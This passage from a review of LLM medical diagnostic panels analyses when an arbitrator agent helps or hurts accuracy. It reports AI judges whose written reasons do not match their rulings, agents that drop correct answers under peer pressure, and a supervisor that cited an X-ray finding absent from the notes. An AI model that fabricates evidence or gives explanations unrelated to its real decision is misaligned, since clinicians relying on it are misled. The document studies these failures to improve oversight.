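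The cases may favor a critic. The journal selects them because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms. A critic that keeps questioning the obvious diagnosis will do well on such cases, but among ordinary patients it could cause unnecessary tests and overturn correct diagnoses.

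Microsoft's team published newer results in *Science* on October 22, 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of the journal cases (박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*), compared with 22 percent for doctors without reference materials and 36 percent for doctors with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency admissions, the system was right in 80 percent of cases and doctors in 47 percent.

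The headline of Antipov (2026), *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, links the new result to GPT-5, a later model than o3, so that result can't be compared directly with the earlier scores. The doctors were also generalists, whereas a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists or a team. In any case, comparing doctors with the whole system can't show whether the challenger helped.

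### A critic that did not help

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic directly and found no overall benefit. The paper's agent runs on a hospital's own computers, so patient data can stay on site. It interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. The main test used 551 cases from hospital records, covering seven diseases.

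The researchers then added a second agent to criticize the list of possible diagnoses. Accuracy was 87.1 percent with the critic and 88.4 percent without it. The difference is about seven cases, too few to show that the critic lowered accuracy. The critic did show some benefit for pneumonia, the hardest disease for the agents to diagnose. Zhang and colleagues left the critic out of the rest of their study.

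Errors in the reference diagnoses could hide a small effect in either direction. Physicians reviewed 181 of the cases and found that in 4.4 percent, the agent's diagnosis was clinically valid but differed from the hospital record. In one case, the agent diagnosed inflammation of a fatty pouch on the bowel, as the radiologist had. The hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so the record listed diverticulitis, a different bowel disease. If a critic had led the agent to change its diagnosis to diverticulitis, the agent's score would have risen.

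Running the same agent several times was more useful than adding the critic. Zhang and colleagues ran each case five times and measured how consistent the diagnoses were. In the most consistent half of cases, 98.9 percent of the diagnoses were right. A hospital can use this measure to identify the cases that most need a doctor's attention, though it doesn't correct any errors.

### Reviewer, stronger model or more computation?

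A system with a reviewer usually has other advantages over the system it is compared with, such as access to a stronger model. When a council's weaker members accept an answer that GPT-5.2 would have given alone, the council beats its average member, but a hospital could get the same answer by using only GPT-5.2.

More opinions can also raise accuracy without any overruling, as they probably did for UCAgents when the supervisor confirmed the first answer. Nearly every reviewing layer also uses more computation. UCAgents cost 4.5 cents per question with GPT-4, five times as much as a single agent. A fairer comparison would be with self-consistency at the same cost. Nguyen and colleagues found that this simple method did as well as their panel, and Zhu and colleagues found in their audit that gains were uneven even over a single copy of the model.

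In three of these studies, the researchers kept the underlying model fixed and changed only one reviewing agent. The senior doctor was right in 61 of 80 runs, and the specialist it replaced was right in 55. UCAgents scored 61.0 percent with its supervisor and 57.5 percent without. The hospital agent scored 87.1 percent with its critic and 88.4 percent without. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but the tests were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

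The clearest effect came from the leader's questions to the critics in UCAgents. These changed how the senior agent examined the arguments, but the system had a senior agent with or without the questions. None of these comparisons was between a senior agent and a majority vote on the same opinions, so they don't show how often a senior agent recovers a correct minority diagnosis or overturns a correct majority one.

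## When does an arbitrator recover more diagnoses than it loses?

Whether an arbitrator recovers more correct diagnoses than it loses depends on how well it judges cases where opinions are split and how often the majority was right.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that one side of every split is right, as when a panel accepts or rejects a single diagnosis. Three rates then determine the result:

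- q is the share of splits on which the majority is right.
- r is the share of correct minorities that the arbitrator recovers.
- h is the share of correct majorities that the arbitrator overturns.

Recoveries make up r(1 − q) of all splits and wrong overturns make up hq, so the arbitrator helps only if

r(1 − q) > hq.

This condition means that the arbitrator must be right on splits more often than the majority is. The arbitrator is right on a split if it keeps a correct majority diagnosis or recovers a correct minority one, so its accuracy on splits is (1 − h)q + r(1 − q). This is greater than the majority's accuracy, q, exactly when r(1 − q) is greater than hq. The net gain is the difference between the two accuracies multiplied by the share of cases that split.

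In the earlier example of three independent agents who are each right 70 percent of the time, the panel splits on 63 percent of cases, and the majority is right in 70 percent of those splits. The majority's accuracy on splits equals each agent's own accuracy for any three independent agents of equal skill. If each agent is right with probability p, exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p) and exactly one is right with probability 3p(1 − p)². The ratio of these probabilities is p to 1 − p, so the majority is right in a fraction p of splits.

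An arbitrator that is right on 80 percent of these splits raises the panel's overall accuracy from 78.4 to 84.7 percent, but one that is right on 60 percent lowers it to 72.1 percent. A fourth agent as skilled as the panel members, judging each case independently, would be right on 70 percent of the splits and on average leave accuracy unchanged. To improve accuracy, the arbitrator must be more skilled than the panel members or learn something from their reasons that it would miss by judging the case on its own.

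The table shows how the requirement rises with the quality of the majority.

| Majority right on splits (q) | r must exceed h by a factor of | Largest h allowed if r is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 60% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 26% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 15% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 7% |

A reviewer that improves a weak panel can therefore make a strong one less accurate, even if its own behavior stays the same. Some reviewers make even weak panels less accurate. A plain language-model judge that Yang and colleagues used for comparison recovered 6.7 percent of correct minorities and overturned 10.4 percent of correct majorities on one set of school-level mathematics problems. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any panel whose majority is right on more than 39 percent of its splits.

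*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on cases that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Teams of leading models did not always beat the best single model, and the gains again depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

### When neither side of a split is right

If a panel has to name a diagnosis, the majority and the minority can both be wrong. An arbitrator that only chooses between them can't recover or lose a correct diagnosis on those splits. The term 1 − q in the rule must then be replaced with the share of splits on which the minority is right, which is smaller.

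When the three Qwen3-32B agents that Nguyen and colleagues tested on MedQA split two to one, the majority was right 60.5 percent of the time, the lone agent 27.7 percent, and no agent 11.8 percent. With those figures, an arbitrator would recover more correct answers than it lost only if r were more than 2.2 times h. Treating every majority error as a case where the lone agent was right would wrongly lower that factor to 1.5. Across the study's six combinations of model and question set, the correct factor ranged from 1.3 to 2.2.

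An arbitrator that can propose its own diagnosis might also solve some cases that every panel member got wrong. The simpler form of the rule still applies then because it compares only the two accuracies.

The same data suggest that a senior agent should be at least as accurate as a vote among five answers from a single copy of the model. On the questions where the panel had split, that vote was more accurate than the panel's first majority in all six combinations, by 1.6 to 9.0 points. For Qwen3-32B on MedQA, using the vote to settle the splits would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. The model that gave the five answers had never seen the specialists' opinions, so a senior agent that reads them should be able to do better. The comparison isn't exact, because the five answers were generated with more randomness than the panel's.

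### Two arbitrators on the same 686 splits

*Minority Sentinel* applies this accounting to real disagreements among three models, which discussed general rather than medical questions for two rounds before voting. The models split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the lone model was right in 175 of those splits. The paper compares two arbitrators on these splits. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, read the whole discussion and chose an answer. A small statistical classifier instead estimated whether the minority was right.

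| | Language-model judge | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries | 70 | 39 |
| Wrong overturns | 94 | 9 |
| Correct minorities recovered (r) | 40.0% | 22.3% |
| Correct majorities overturned (h) | 18.4% | 1.8% |
| Right on splits | 71.0% | 78.9% |
| Net gain | −1.37 points | +1.71 points |

The researchers report that the majority was right on 74.5 percent of split votes. The classifier was right more often than the majority, and the judge less often. But the judge recovered almost twice as many correct answers as the classifier, so a study that reported only recoveries would have wrongly ranked the judge higher.

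The judge's net loss is less certain than the classifier's net gain. Only overturned answers affect the difference. The judge recovered 70 diagnoses and lost 94, and if each overturn were equally likely to help or hurt, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The classifier recovered 39 and lost 9, a gap that would almost never occur by chance, although the researchers' choice of thresholds makes the classifier look better.

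### What the classifier looks at

The classifier never tries to answer the question. It works from 22 measurements of the discussion, which fall into three groups:

- Ten describe how the models argued. Examples are whether the lone model kept its answer throughout, how often each side brought in new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the models gave at the start.
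- Eight come from GPT-4o, which grades each side's reasoning from 1 to 5 without seeing the correct answer. It also marks faults such as a gap in the majority's logic.

Two of the four voting measurements can't help in a two-to-one split, because the margin is always one vote and the number of different final answers is always two.

He and colleagues fed these measurements to LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the chance that the minority is right. Endorsements mattered most, and the classifier was more likely to overturn the vote if the lone model's reasoning had earned nearly as much support as the majority's.

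In the invented case of the man with chest pain, the surgeon agent might defend aortic dissection through both rounds and cite the blood pressure readings, while the other two agents merely endorse each other. That pattern would favor the surgeon, although a mistaken specialist can be just as persistent. Persistence is weak evidence when an agent has been told to persist, and in six of the nine wrong overturns, the lone model was the one instructed not to change its answer unless it found a real error in its own logic.

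Seven of the nine wrong overturns came from one set of science and engineering questions where, as in diagnosis, a wrong argument may be hard to tell from a right one without knowing the facts. The classifier did best on school mathematics, with 11 recoveries and no wrong overturns, perhaps because a model that points out an arithmetic error leaves a clear sign in the discussion.

The classifier does not depend heavily on GPT-4o's grades. Without them, it recovered 32 diagnoses and wrongly overturned seven, for a net gain of 1.43 points. He and colleagues argue that a classifier succeeds where a judge fails because it doesn't share the models' blind spots. Their results fit that explanation, but the classifier may also have done better because it intervened less often, overturning 48 majorities compared with the judge's 164. They didn't test a judge that intervened only when it was very confident.

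### The threshold and the small samples behind it

The classifier overturns a majority only if its score passes a threshold. If the scores were accurate probabilities, any threshold above 0.5 should produce a net gain. But when He and colleagues applied a single threshold to all the questions, they found a net gain only for thresholds from 0.61 to 0.95. The scores therefore overstated the minority's chances of being right.

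For the main result, the researchers set a separate threshold for each of the six question sets. They tried values from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest net gain among those that preserved at least 95 percent of correct majorities.

They divided the splits into five parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so that the classifier was never tested on its own training questions. But they chose the thresholds using the correct answers to the same questions they used to report the gain. This makes the result look better than it would on new questions, especially in small samples. One set had only 33 splits, and its threshold produced five recoveries and no wrong overturns. On another set, the chosen threshold of 0.94 allowed only one overturn, which was correct.

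The positive result on all six sets is also less impressive than it sounds. A threshold high enough to prevent every overturn gives a net gain of zero, so the best threshold found will rarely give a net loss. The researchers found a gain from each of 20 random starting points, but always on the same 686 splits. The best single threshold for all six sets gave a gain of 1.08 points, which is probably a fairer estimate, though they also chose this threshold on the same questions. He and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend that future work report the uncertainty.

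A hospital would have to train and tune such a classifier on its own panel's disagreements. If the panel disagreed on about 17 percent of cases, as the Qwen3-32B agents did on MedQA, the hospital would need almost 4,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses to collect 686 disagreements, and few of those patients would have any given dangerous disease.

### How the study counts splits where both answers are wrong

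He et al. sort every split into one of two groups, minority correct or majority correct, and have no group for splits where both answers are wrong. For comparison, they include a rule that always sides with the minority. They count 175 correct and 511 wrong overturns for this rule, which add up to all 686 splits. An overturn that replaces one wrong answer with another would therefore count as wrong, although it does not reduce accuracy.

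The published totals make it much more likely than not that both sides were wrong in some of the splits. No model was right on 275 of the 1,754 questions. If the majority was right on all 511 of the remaining splits, then all 275 of those failures were unanimous, and the panel's unanimous answers were wrong 26 percent of the time. A unanimous panel would then be no more reliable than the majority of a divided one, and on the school mathematics problems, the three models would have been right on only 37 of the 61 questions on which they agreed.

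The judge's net loss could turn out to be a gain. The loss would disappear if 24 of the judge's 94 wrong overturns only replaced one wrong answer with another. If the judge overturned splits with no right answer at the same rate as correct majorities, about 130 such splits would account for those 24 overturns. That is just under half of the 275 questions that no model got right. The classifier's gain is less uncertain, because excluding changes from one wrong answer to another from its nine wrong overturns could only increase the gain.

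### When the two mistakes do unequal harm

Net gain treats one recovery and one wrong overturn as canceling out, but their effects on patients may be far from equal. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within hours. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) cites research on septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in which each hour of delay was associated with a 3.6 to 9.9 percent increase in mortality. A false alarm leads to unneeded antibiotics and takes up staff time, but usually does much less harm than a missed case.

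Decision curve analysis, a method for judging medical tests, puts numbers on such comparisons. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20 percent. At that risk, the odds of cancer are one to four, so his choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The break-even rule can include the same weights. Let M be the harm of missing a disease and F the harm of diagnosing it falsely. If the majority has rejected the disease, an arbitrator that accepts some of those diagnoses helps only if

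r(1 − q)M > hqF.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A panel rejects sepsis by two votes to one in 100 patients, 20 of whom have it. The arbitrator recovers 12 of the 20 and wrongly diagnoses sepsis in 24 of the other 80. The same panel and arbitrator have the same record on 100 two-to-one votes against a slow-growing cancer. For sepsis, a miss counts four times as much as a false diagnosis. For the cancer, a false diagnosis counts twice as much as a miss, because it leads straight to major surgery, while a follow-up scan would soon find a missed cancer.

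| | Sepsis | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong overturns | 24 | 24 |
| Weight of a missed disease (M) | 4 | 1 |
| Weight of a false diagnosis (F) | 1 | 2 |
| Harm avoided minus harm added | 48 − 24 = +24 | 12 − 48 = −36 |

Without weights, the arbitrator makes 12 more errors than it corrects in each group. When the errors are weighted, it helps patients with possible sepsis on balance but harms those with possible cancer. It could also help the cancer group if a positive result led to a biopsy instead of surgery, because the weights depend as much on the treatment that follows a diagnosis as on the disease.

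The weights are reversed when the majority has accepted a disease and the arbitrator wants to remove it. A recovery then spares the patient a false diagnosis, and a wrong overturn leaves a real disease untreated. If a miss is four times as bad as a false diagnosis, the arbitrator should add a disease when its probability is above 20 percent, but remove one only when it is more than 80 percent sure the disease is absent. Telling the arbitrator to pick the more likely side would not account for this difference in harm.

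The right weights can't be determined from the data alone. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* therefore uses a range, weighting a missed cancer between 2.33 and about 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to these numbers barely altered the ranking of the AI systems, but that doesn't show how patients would compare the harms. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* recognizes that patients and clinicians can also differ in the risk at which they would want treatment.

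Weighting errors differently can also change which AI system ranks highest. Reyna and colleagues ran a sepsis prediction competition and scored entries on clinical usefulness, penalizing late or missed cases more than false alarms. At two hospital systems that had supplied training data, entries with a higher AUROC also tended to score higher on usefulness, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84. At a third hospital system, which had supplied no training data, the correlation was only 0.05.

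### What a study of a clinical arbitrator should report

General standards for testing diagnostic AI already exist. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out minimum criteria. To show whether an arbitrator helps, a study also needs to report:

- Splits. Researchers should give the number of splits and how often the majority, the minority or nobody was right. They should separate diagnoses that the majority accepted from those it rejected, since the harms differ. If the panel judges a list, they should count both diagnoses and patients.
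- Recoveries and wrong overturns, as two separate counts. Changes from one wrong answer to another need their own line.
- Unanimous errors, which an arbitrator of splits never sees. The Qwen3-32B agents were unanimous and wrong on 8.2 percent of MedQA questions before discussion, about half of all the errors a majority vote would have made.
- The severity of the errors that the arbitrator corrected and of those it introduced. Misaghi and colleagues graded harm in their eye cases as mild, moderate or severe, and reserved "severe" for permanent loss of vision, loss of the eye or a threat to life. Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only if all three doctors who rated it agreed.

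The definition of a recovery matters as much as the count. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full table of what happened to the first majority answer in discussions among agents. On its medical questions, the panel moved from a wrong majority to a right final answer in 56.19 percent of cases and from right to wrong in only 0.38 percent. Nearly all of this improvement came from answers that no agent had given at the start. A correct minority changed the result in just 0.38 percent of cases, and the panel suppressed a correct minority in 1.77 percent.

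A study also needs enough overturned cases to rule out chance. In the earlier example of 40 recoveries and 25 wrong overturns in 1,000 cases, an arbitrator that could not tell a correct majority from a wrong one would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. With the same rates in 2,000 cases, it would do so about 1 percent of the time.

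## What goes wrong when the arbitrator is a language model?

An arbitrator improves a panel only if it is right on split cases more often than the majority. A language model in that role often has the same gaps in knowledge as the agents it reviews. Its decision can also depend on things that have little to do with the patient, such as how many agents took each side or how long their arguments are.

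### Gaps the arbitrator shares with the panel

When one model plays every role, the arbitrator has the same training as the specialists. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models that grade medical text, warns that a GPT model may give high marks to another GPT model's text because neither model can recognize the errors in it. Such an arbitrator can still help if recognizing a good argument is easier than thinking of it. In the invented case of the man with chest pain, the model might overlook the difference between his arms when it plays the cardiologist, but see why it matters once the surgeon agent points it out.

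Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested how well models catch another agent's errors. Ghafouri took correct runs by AI agents in a simulated hospital record system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six open models then judged the faulty and correct versions separately.

The hardest errors to catch were values that an agent had misreported from the patient's record. Single judges caught 49 percent of them on average, but a majority of the six judges caught only 35 percent, because most of the judges missed the same ones. MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses even though it is tuned for medicine, while the other five judges missed none.

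*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a comparison of five judge models with clinicians. The best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges into a jury helped only a little.

### An arbitrator from another developer

A model from a different developer may have different gaps. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried different supervisors on 40 rare-disease cases. Three doctor agents discussed each case, and the supervisor then ranked ten diagnoses. The table shows in how many cases each supervisor ranked the right diagnosis first.

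| Panel | o4-mini supervisor (OpenAI) | Gemini supervisor (Google) | Claude supervisor (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three o4-mini agents | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Three Gemini agents | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Three Claude agents | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| One of each | 16 | 16 | 17 |

The single-model panels were right 25 percent of the time with a supervisor from the same developer and 31 percent with one from another. Most of the difference came from the o4-mini panel. Working alone, o4-mini put the right diagnosis first in four cases and Gemini did so in 12, so the Gemini supervisor may have helped that panel just by being better at diagnosing these diseases. The mixed panel did best under every supervisor, and changing its supervisor changed its score by only one case. In this small test, having different models on the panel mattered more than the choice of supervisor.

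The advantage was smaller on the full set of about 500 rare-disease cases. The mixed panel ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.3 percent of them, compared with 37.6 percent for Gemini alone. It included the right diagnosis in its top ten in 61.4 percent of cases, compared with 57.1 percent for the best single-company panel.

Mixing models from different developers did not always protect a correct minority. One patient had stretch marks, high uric acid, high blood fats and signs of kidney damage. The o4-mini agent began with the right diagnosis, focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, which scars the kidney's filters. The Gemini and Claude agents favored hormonal and fat-tissue disorders, which also explain the stretch marks. By its second turn, the o4-mini agent had dropped that diagnosis, and the supervisor left it off the final list.

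That supervisor also ran on o4-mini, which had ranked the right diagnosis first when it worked on the case alone, so a gap in knowledge doesn't explain the error. The supervisor's instructions may have contributed, because they told it to challenge the doctors where needed but also to "drive consensus".

A model from another developer can also be a worse judge. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes a judge that called 44 percent of a set of clinical answers unsafe, while the majority of physicians called only 6.7 percent unsafe. Physicians also reviewed 46 answers that this judge had called unsafe and a second judge, Sonnet, had called safe, and they agreed with Sonnet on all 46. An arbitrator that rejected answers as readily as the first judge could overturn many correct diagnoses.

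### Following the head count

An arbitrator usually sees how many agents support each answer. That number is useful evidence because the majority is right on most splits, but an arbitrator that always follows the majority gives the same result as a vote. The final step in the system that Nguyen and colleagues tested came close to doing this. The judge in *Minority Sentinel* overruled the majority more freely, but lost more correct answers than it gained.

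AgentAuditor, the system that Yang and colleagues built, tries to direct the arbitrator's attention to the arguments. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, so that the agents' arguments form a tree. The agents share a path for as long as they agree, and the tree forks where they part.
3. At each fork, the arbitrator, called the auditor, sees the last shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch with the sounder facts and logic.
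4. The auditor follows that branch to the next fork, and continues until it reaches an answer.

In one example, the agents had to work out how many pizzas to buy for six friends. One agent added cheese and pepperoni slices together, although the two kinds of pizza were cut into different numbers of slices. Another counted a seventh person. Each full solution read smoothly, but the mistakes were easier to see at the points where the solutions diverged.

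Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on problems with known answers, where some branches led to the right answer and others to a wrong one, and rewarded it for choosing the right branch. They balanced the examples so that the more popular branch was not reliably right and the auditor could not succeed by always choosing it.

The table shows how often each method was right on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and AMC, a set of math competition problems. The "solver" is a model that works out the problem again.

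| Problems | Majority vote | Ordinary model judge | Solver | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, majority right | 100% | 89.60% | 76.87% | 97.28% |
| GSM8K, minority right | 0% | 6.70% | 34.65% | 65.35% |
| AMC, majority right | 100% | 83.33% | 75.00% | 91.67% |
| AMC, minority right | 0% | 72.73% | 3.64% | 81.82% |

AgentAuditor recovered more correct minority answers than the ordinary judge on both sets and overturned fewer correct majority answers. Yang and colleagues don't state how many problems each row covers, but AgentAuditor's GSM8K percentages are consistent with 147 problems where the majority was right and 101 where the minority was. If those counts are right, AgentAuditor recovered 66 correct answers and lost four, while the ordinary judge recovered about seven and lost about 15.

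The AMC results are much weaker evidence, because most of the percentages suggest groups of only 12 and 11 problems. The rise from 72.73 to 81.82 percent would then come from a single problem, a change from eight of 11 to nine. The solver's 3.64 percent doesn't match any whole number of problems out of 11 and is probably a misprint for 63.64 percent, which is seven of 11.

A further test on general-knowledge questions separates the effects of the tree and the training. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, a majority vote scored 59.9 percent and an ordinary judge scored 58.5. The tree scored 60.9 without training and 63.4 with it. On MuSiQue, where each answer combines facts from several passages, the tree accounted for more than half of the gain over a majority vote.

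On TriviaQA, the trained auditor recovered a smaller share of correct minority answers than the ordinary judge, 47.7 percent against 53.0 percent. It scored higher overall because it changed the majority's answer less often, on 26 percent of contested questions compared with the judge's 46 percent. In 76 percent of the majority's errors, no agent had given the right answer, so neither the auditor nor the judge could recover it.

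Yang and colleagues did not test AgentAuditor on patients' cases. It may work less well there because two specialists can agree on every finding and differ only in how much weight to give a missing fever, whereas a step in a calculation is either right or wrong. The researchers also warn that a wrong step can look plausible when the auditor has nothing outside the discussion to check it against.

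### Hiding votes and names

AgentAuditor's prompt still shows how many agents support each branch, although it includes an instruction to ignore popularity. A system could remove the numbers and give the arbitrator one argument for each diagnosis, however many agents made it. This has not been tested in any of the clinical systems described so far, and the arbitrator would lose the evidence that a majority provides.

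*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reports a closer test of removing names. In the study, agents revised their answers after reading one other agent's. Normally the prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the other as a peer's. The researchers measured how often an agent that disagreed with its peer switched to the peer's answer, and how often it kept its own. All the agents ran on the same model, so the two rates should be about equal without labels.

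On professional medicine questions with labels, the model Qwen-32B switched its answer 80 percent of the time and kept it 19 percent. Without the labels, the rates were 51 and 49 percent. Removing the labels made agents abandon correct answers for wrong ones 64.3 percent less often, but they replaced wrong answers with correct ones only 14.9 percent less often. This is a much better tradeoff than Hussain and Nielbo got by instructing agents to resist conformity.

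The effect varied between models. Removing the labels had little effect on Mistral-7B, but it switched Llama-8B from favoring its peer to favoring itself. Choi and colleagues tested agents in a debate, not an arbitrator that reads several opinions.

Hiding role names such as "radiologist" would prevent the deference to job titles that Zhu and colleagues found in their audit. Hiding them makes most sense when every agent runs on the same model. If the radiologist agent runs on a model trained to read scans, its title is useful information for the arbitrator.

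### Long, confident and familiar arguments

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models prefer their own medical writing. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which.

A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good. To allow for this, the researchers compared rankings of the same answer:

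answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. This bias is +2, for example, if a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

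Hiding the names did not reduce this bias. On 200 of the questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The models were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Removing the list of grading criteria didn't help either.

This bias may matter little when the whole panel runs on one model, because both sides' arguments are equally familiar to the arbitrator. It matters more on a mixed panel if the arbitrator runs on the same model as one of the members, because that member's argument then has an advantage, whether it belongs to the majority or the minority. Yuan and colleagues' main design has this weakness, since o4-mini both supervised the panel and sat on it. An arbitrator from a developer with no model on the panel should avoid this problem, though none of these studies compared the two arrangements.

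Ansari and colleagues also found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because longer answers can be more complete, and completeness was one of the grading criteria. The researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgments, so it is unclear how much of the preference for longer answers was a mistake.

Other studies suggest that the preference for length depends on the judge. The two judges in *MeditronFO* (2026), which compares medical models, preferred longer answers only slightly, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14. Outside medicine, most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can read images and found that many favored a wordier version of an answer even though the meaning was the same.

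A confident tone may also help a wrong argument. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists confident tone among the known biases of model judges. In the case of the man who had been drinking, CAMP's arbitrator counted one specialist's lower stated confidence against that specialist. Withholding the confidence figures would be easy, but Lu and colleagues didn't report a comparison of results with and without them.

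The order of the arguments can also change a ruling. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the branches, their trained auditor's accuracy moved by less than one point, but it changed its decision on 11.9 percent of MuSiQue questions and 6.1 percent of TriviaQA questions. A patient's diagnosis could therefore depend on which specialist the program listed first, even if overall accuracy is stable. A hospital could run the arbitrator twice with the order reversed and send the case to a doctor if the ruling changes. Ansari and colleagues shuffled the order in their medical test, but they did it to measure the judges fairly, not to improve a diagnosis.

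### Findings that are not in the notes

An arbitrator can also base its ruling on something that no one observed in the patient. This seems to have happened in a transcript published by Yuan and colleagues, although they present the case as a success. The opening message gave the panel three findings: a small jaw with a cleft palate and a tongue that falls back, a high palate, and "abnormal thorax morphology", which means only that the chest had an unusual shape.

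One agent suggested cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disorder, and explained that it causes gaps in the back of the ribs. In the next round, the same agent discussed "multiple posterior rib gaps" as if the notes had described them. Another agent called the gaps a radiological finding. The supervisor then chose the syndrome, citing "the pathognomonic finding of posterior rib gaps". A pathognomonic finding is one that identifies a disease by itself.

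No message in the transcript reports an X-ray. The diagnosis was correct, and the researchers' summary of the case mentions rib gaps, but the message the panel received did not. The agents took a finding they would expect from the disease and used it as evidence for the disease, and the same reasoning could have supported a wrong diagnosis just as well.

Ghafouri's test suggests that access to the original record helps more than access to the agents' explanations. Ghafouri scored each judge on how much more often it flagged a faulty run than the correct version, where 0 means it flagged both equally often and 1 is perfect. Judges shown only the final answer scored about 0 and flagged more than half of the correct runs. Showing them the data the record system returned raised the score by 0.39 over showing them only the agent's actions.

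Adding the agent's own reasoning did not help overall, and for misreported values it lowered the score by 0.18. The explanation may have made the false value sound right. An arbitrator that reads three fluent specialist opinions before the notes could make the same mistake.

CAMP gives its arbitrator the notes and instructs it to check each specialist's quotations against them. An ordinary program could do part of this more reliably by searching the notes for the exact words and marking any quotation it can't find. It would have flagged "multiple posterior rib gaps", but it would not catch an accurate quotation that leaves out crucial words, such as "pneumonia" taken from "no sign of pneumonia".

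The closest medical test of such a program is Ghafouri's, in which a rule-based checker caught 71 percent of the planted errors. It found every skipped blood test but no wrong medical codes, while the judges caught almost all the wrong codes. The checker and a majority of the judges together caught 97 percent. The checker's rules covered many of the kinds of error Ghafouri planted, so it would probably do worse on kinds they don't cover. Nobody has shown how it would affect a diagnostic panel.

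### Reasons that do not explain the ruling

Lu and colleagues describe the arbitrator's written ruling in the mastitis case as an "interpretable arbitration trace". The ruling is easy to follow, but that doesn't prove the model accepted mastitis for the reasons it gave. A model can produce a good argument for an answer it chose because of the number of opinions in its favor or a familiar style.

Two medical studies found judges whose explanations or scores did not match their decisions. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models that Ansari and colleagues tested, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but in the same response ranked those answers 2.22 places higher than the others did.

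Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty run safe. Nine of the explanations included the fact that the reported value contradicted the patient's record, but the verdict was still "safe".

The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) treats a model's reasoning as a more sensitive sign of yielding to pressure than its answer, because the reasoning can shift while the answer stays the same. The title of *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. An agent's written agreement may therefore be an incomplete account of what the model has computed.

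This creates a risk for the clinician who reads the ruling, because a well-argued paragraph from an "attending physician" hides the disagreement that a two-to-one vote would show. Yang and colleagues warn that people could trust their own system too much, since a structured review may appear more reliable than a vote.

Researchers can test whether an arbitrator's stated reason affected its ruling by changing one input at a time. For the man with chest pain, they could delete the blood pressure readings from the notes and from the surgeon agent's argument, then run the arbitrator again. If it still chose aortic dissection, the readings had not decided the ruling. They could also keep every argument the same and reverse the vote count. If the ruling changed, the arbitrator had followed the count, whatever reasons it gave. This method doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis, so a hospital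 could use it on its own cases. None of the studies described here has applied it to a clinical arbitrator.

### New evidence in place of more argument

Shuffling arguments or hiding names can make an arbitrator fairer, but neither gives it new information about the patient. In Ghafouri's test, new information made the largest difference. Data from the record system raised the judges' score by 0.39, while changing their instructions changed it by at most 0.10, and combining all six judges raised it by about 0.04 over the best single judge.

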